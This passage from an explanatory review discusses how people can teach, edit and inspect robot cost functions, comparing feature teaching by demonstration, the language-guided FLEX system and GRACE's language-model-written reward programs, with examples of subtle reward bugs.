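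Constraints can also interact. "Stay 50 centimetres from the customer" and "put the glass within 40 centimetres of the customer" are each sensible, but together they rule out every plan. A limit on a weighted sum of features has the same problems with units and overlapping features as a cost, and a constraint stored in a neural network is no easier to read than a neural cost. Constraints are easier to read and check when each parameter describes something that a person can measure separately and that the robot must obey regardless of the rest, and this matters more than the number of parameters.

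### Teaching one feature at a time

A neural network can learn its own features from raw measurements, as in guided cost learning. Engineers then don't have to write the features, but nobody can read them. The network also has to learn both the features and their weights from the same demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues separate these two tasks by asking people to teach each feature directly.

To teach a robot to keep a cup away from a laptop, a person holds the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels right. The software assumes that the feature's value falls steadily along this movement, so a recording with 31 states gives 465 pairs in which the earlier state should have the higher value. It trains a small neural network to rank the pairs correctly, and to give all the starting points one value and all the end points another. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*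 (2020), an earlier version of the work, describes teaching the crowding feature by placing the robot's hand right in front of someone and moving it out to an imaginary ellipse, which extends further in front of them than to their sides. Once the robot has all its features, it learns their weights from a few ordinary demonstrations.

Bobu and colleagues used a real seven-joint arm to compare this with a neural reward learned from demonstrations alone. When the robot lacked only one feature, teaching it that feature gave a reward closer to the true one in all three tasks, whatever the amount of data. This held even when 12 novices taught the feature by moving a simulated arm with a mouse, while the neural reward used an expert's demonstrations on the real robot.

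The results were weaker when the robot started with no features. With features taught by an expert, the learned reward was again closer to the true one overall, although the neural reward was about as close when only one simple feature mattered. Features taught by the novices gave no reliable advantage. Teaching with a mouse was harder than it would be on a real arm, so novices may be able to do better than this. But they all had technical backgrounds, and the experimenters told them which features to teach. At home, people would have to notice for themselves which features the robot is missing.

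The resulting cost function is only partly readable. It has a short list of named features with weights, but each feature is a neural network, and its name describes what the teacher meant rather than what the network computes. Training on positions and orientations together was surprisingly difficult because of accidental correlations between them, so Bobu and colleagues gave each network only one of the two. Someone therefore had to know in advance which one mattered for each feature.

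### Correcting the feature list in words

People can also say what matters. "Don't spill coffee on my laptop" names the laptop, while a detour around it has many possible explanations. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses such corrections to choose the features and leaves the weights to demonstrations. Its system, FLEX, passes each correction to a language model, which can make three kinds of edit:

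1. Add a feature, such as distance from the laptop, if the existing ones don't cover the complaint.
2. Generalise a feature, for example from laptops to all electronic devices.
3. Remove features that don't matter, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

The language model also writes the code that computes each feature. The demonstrations then set the weights under the maximum-entropy model.

The first tests used a grid of 81 squares, where a robot had to avoid things like hot kitchen appliances. They included three other systems for comparison. ALGAE, an earlier method, only adds features. The second system starts with an exhaustive list and only removes features, and the third asks the language model to rewrite the whole list at once. In the table, rewards are scaled so that the best possible trajectory scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

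| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE (adds only) | Removes only | Rewrites the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Remove | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and remove | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Remove and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

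The experimenters designed these cases around the three edits FLEX can make, so its lead over systems that can make only one of them is unsurprising. The comparison with the system that rewrites the list is more informative, because that system could have made any of the edits.

In a second test, a simulated arm carried coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball and received five corrections in a row. FLEX learned the true reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other systems got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. FLEX also did well when corrections typed by 12 participants were combined with expert demonstrations on a real arm.

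One of the coffee scenarios shows why it helps to check the features as well as the behaviour. A phone lies so close to a laptop that a robot with only a laptop feature avoids both, and the user says they are satisfied. When someone takes the laptop away, the robot no longer avoids the phone. The user could have found this problem earlier by reading the feature list, but not by watching the robot.

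The edits also need checking, because in separate trials the language model got 8.6% of additions, 5.7% of generalisations and 3.8% of removals wrong. If each correction involves all three steps and the errors are independent, about 60% of sequences of five corrections will contain at least one error, though later corrections may repair some of these errors.

Even when the list is correct, the code can have a problem. The example function in FLEX's prompt adds up how far the hand comes inside a safety margin around each matching object, then divides by the number of objects. Suppose a path over the laptop gets a penalty of 1 when the laptop is the only electronic device on the table. If someone puts four phones at the other end, the penalty for the same path falls to 0.2. A feature written this way then protects the laptop less, even though its name and weight haven't changed.

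FLEX also relies on each scene's description to label every object, for example as "electronic". Its developers expect it to have trouble with unusual personal preferences, for which a language model's common sense is a poor guide. If a user says "stay *even further* away from the laptop", FLEX does not use what this implies about the weight.

### Reward functions as programs

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the entire reward as a Python program, with no description of the task:

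1. The language model looks at demonstrations and writes several candidate programs.
2. The software scores each program by how well it gives high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to others, such as those from random behaviour.
3. The language model rewrites the better programs, using examples that they scored wrongly. The software keeps the best versions and repeats this step many times.
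4. In some tasks, a simulated robot trains on the best program, and its behaviour provides new negative examples.

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on BabyAI, a set of simulated rooms with doors, keys and balls. The table compares the success rates of agents trained on GRACE's programs, on the true reward, and with GAIL, an adversarial imitation method.

| Task | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
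|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Swap two balls between rooms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Many tasks with one reward | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

GRACE needed only eight demonstrations, but the comparison favours it because its programs read the type and colour of every object directly from the simulator, while GAIL's reward model had to work from images. In effect, GRACE already had good features. It roughly matched GAIL (using 200 demonstrations) on three of four simulated walking robots, but scored lower on the humanoid, with about 5,900 points against 6,500. Sapora and colleagues think the language model has trouble processing the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid's state. They also accept that code is poorly suited to rewards that depend on images or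 sound.

Programs make some errors easy to see. In the task with two doors, GRACE often proposed rewards that ignored the order in which the agent opened them. In the task with two balls, some programs rewarded the agent for picking them up and dropping them anywhere. Anyone who knows the task could spot such errors in the code, and Sapora and colleagues say that a suitable negative example easily fixes them.

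Other errors are harder to find. One of the programs printed in the paper rewards an agent for setting a timer on a phone. It finds the requested time by looking for digits in the instruction, and if there are none, it defaults to 60 seconds. An agent told to set a timer for "half an hour" would therefore get the full reward for setting it to one minute.

In the program for a one-legged hopping robot, the comments describe a strong bonus for negative values of features 0 and 1, because they are typical of the expert. But the code adds twice the negative value, which lowers the reward, and a later line subtracts a little more. A value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 points, while a value of +1 lowers it by only 2. Someone who read only the comments would have the preference backwards. The program also identifies its features only by number, so a reader has to look up what each one measures.

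### Has anyone tested whether people find the errors?

None of these papers measured how well people can find mistakes in a learned cost by reading it. Sapora and colleagues describe their rewards as "inherently interpretable and verifiable", but their experiments measure how accurate the programs are and how well agents trained on them perform. The 12 participants in the FLEX study watched the robot and rated its behaviour, but the paper describes no task in which they inspected the features or code. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated the designer and left studies with people to future work.

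Bobu and colleagues came closest to testing whether people can spot a wrong feature. After teaching their features, the novices saw three-dimensional plots of what the robot had learned, and on average they agreed that it had learned the right thing. The better teachers had been more confident of this before they saw the plots, so people seem to have some sense of how well their teaching went. But nobody showed them a plot of a wrong feature to see whether they would notice.

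In a direct test, researchers would plant errors like the one-minute timer in some programs and leave others correct, then count the errors readers find and the false alarms they raise. They could also ask readers to predict the robot's path in a new scene, since the manager at the bar read her feature correctly and still got the wrong behaviour.
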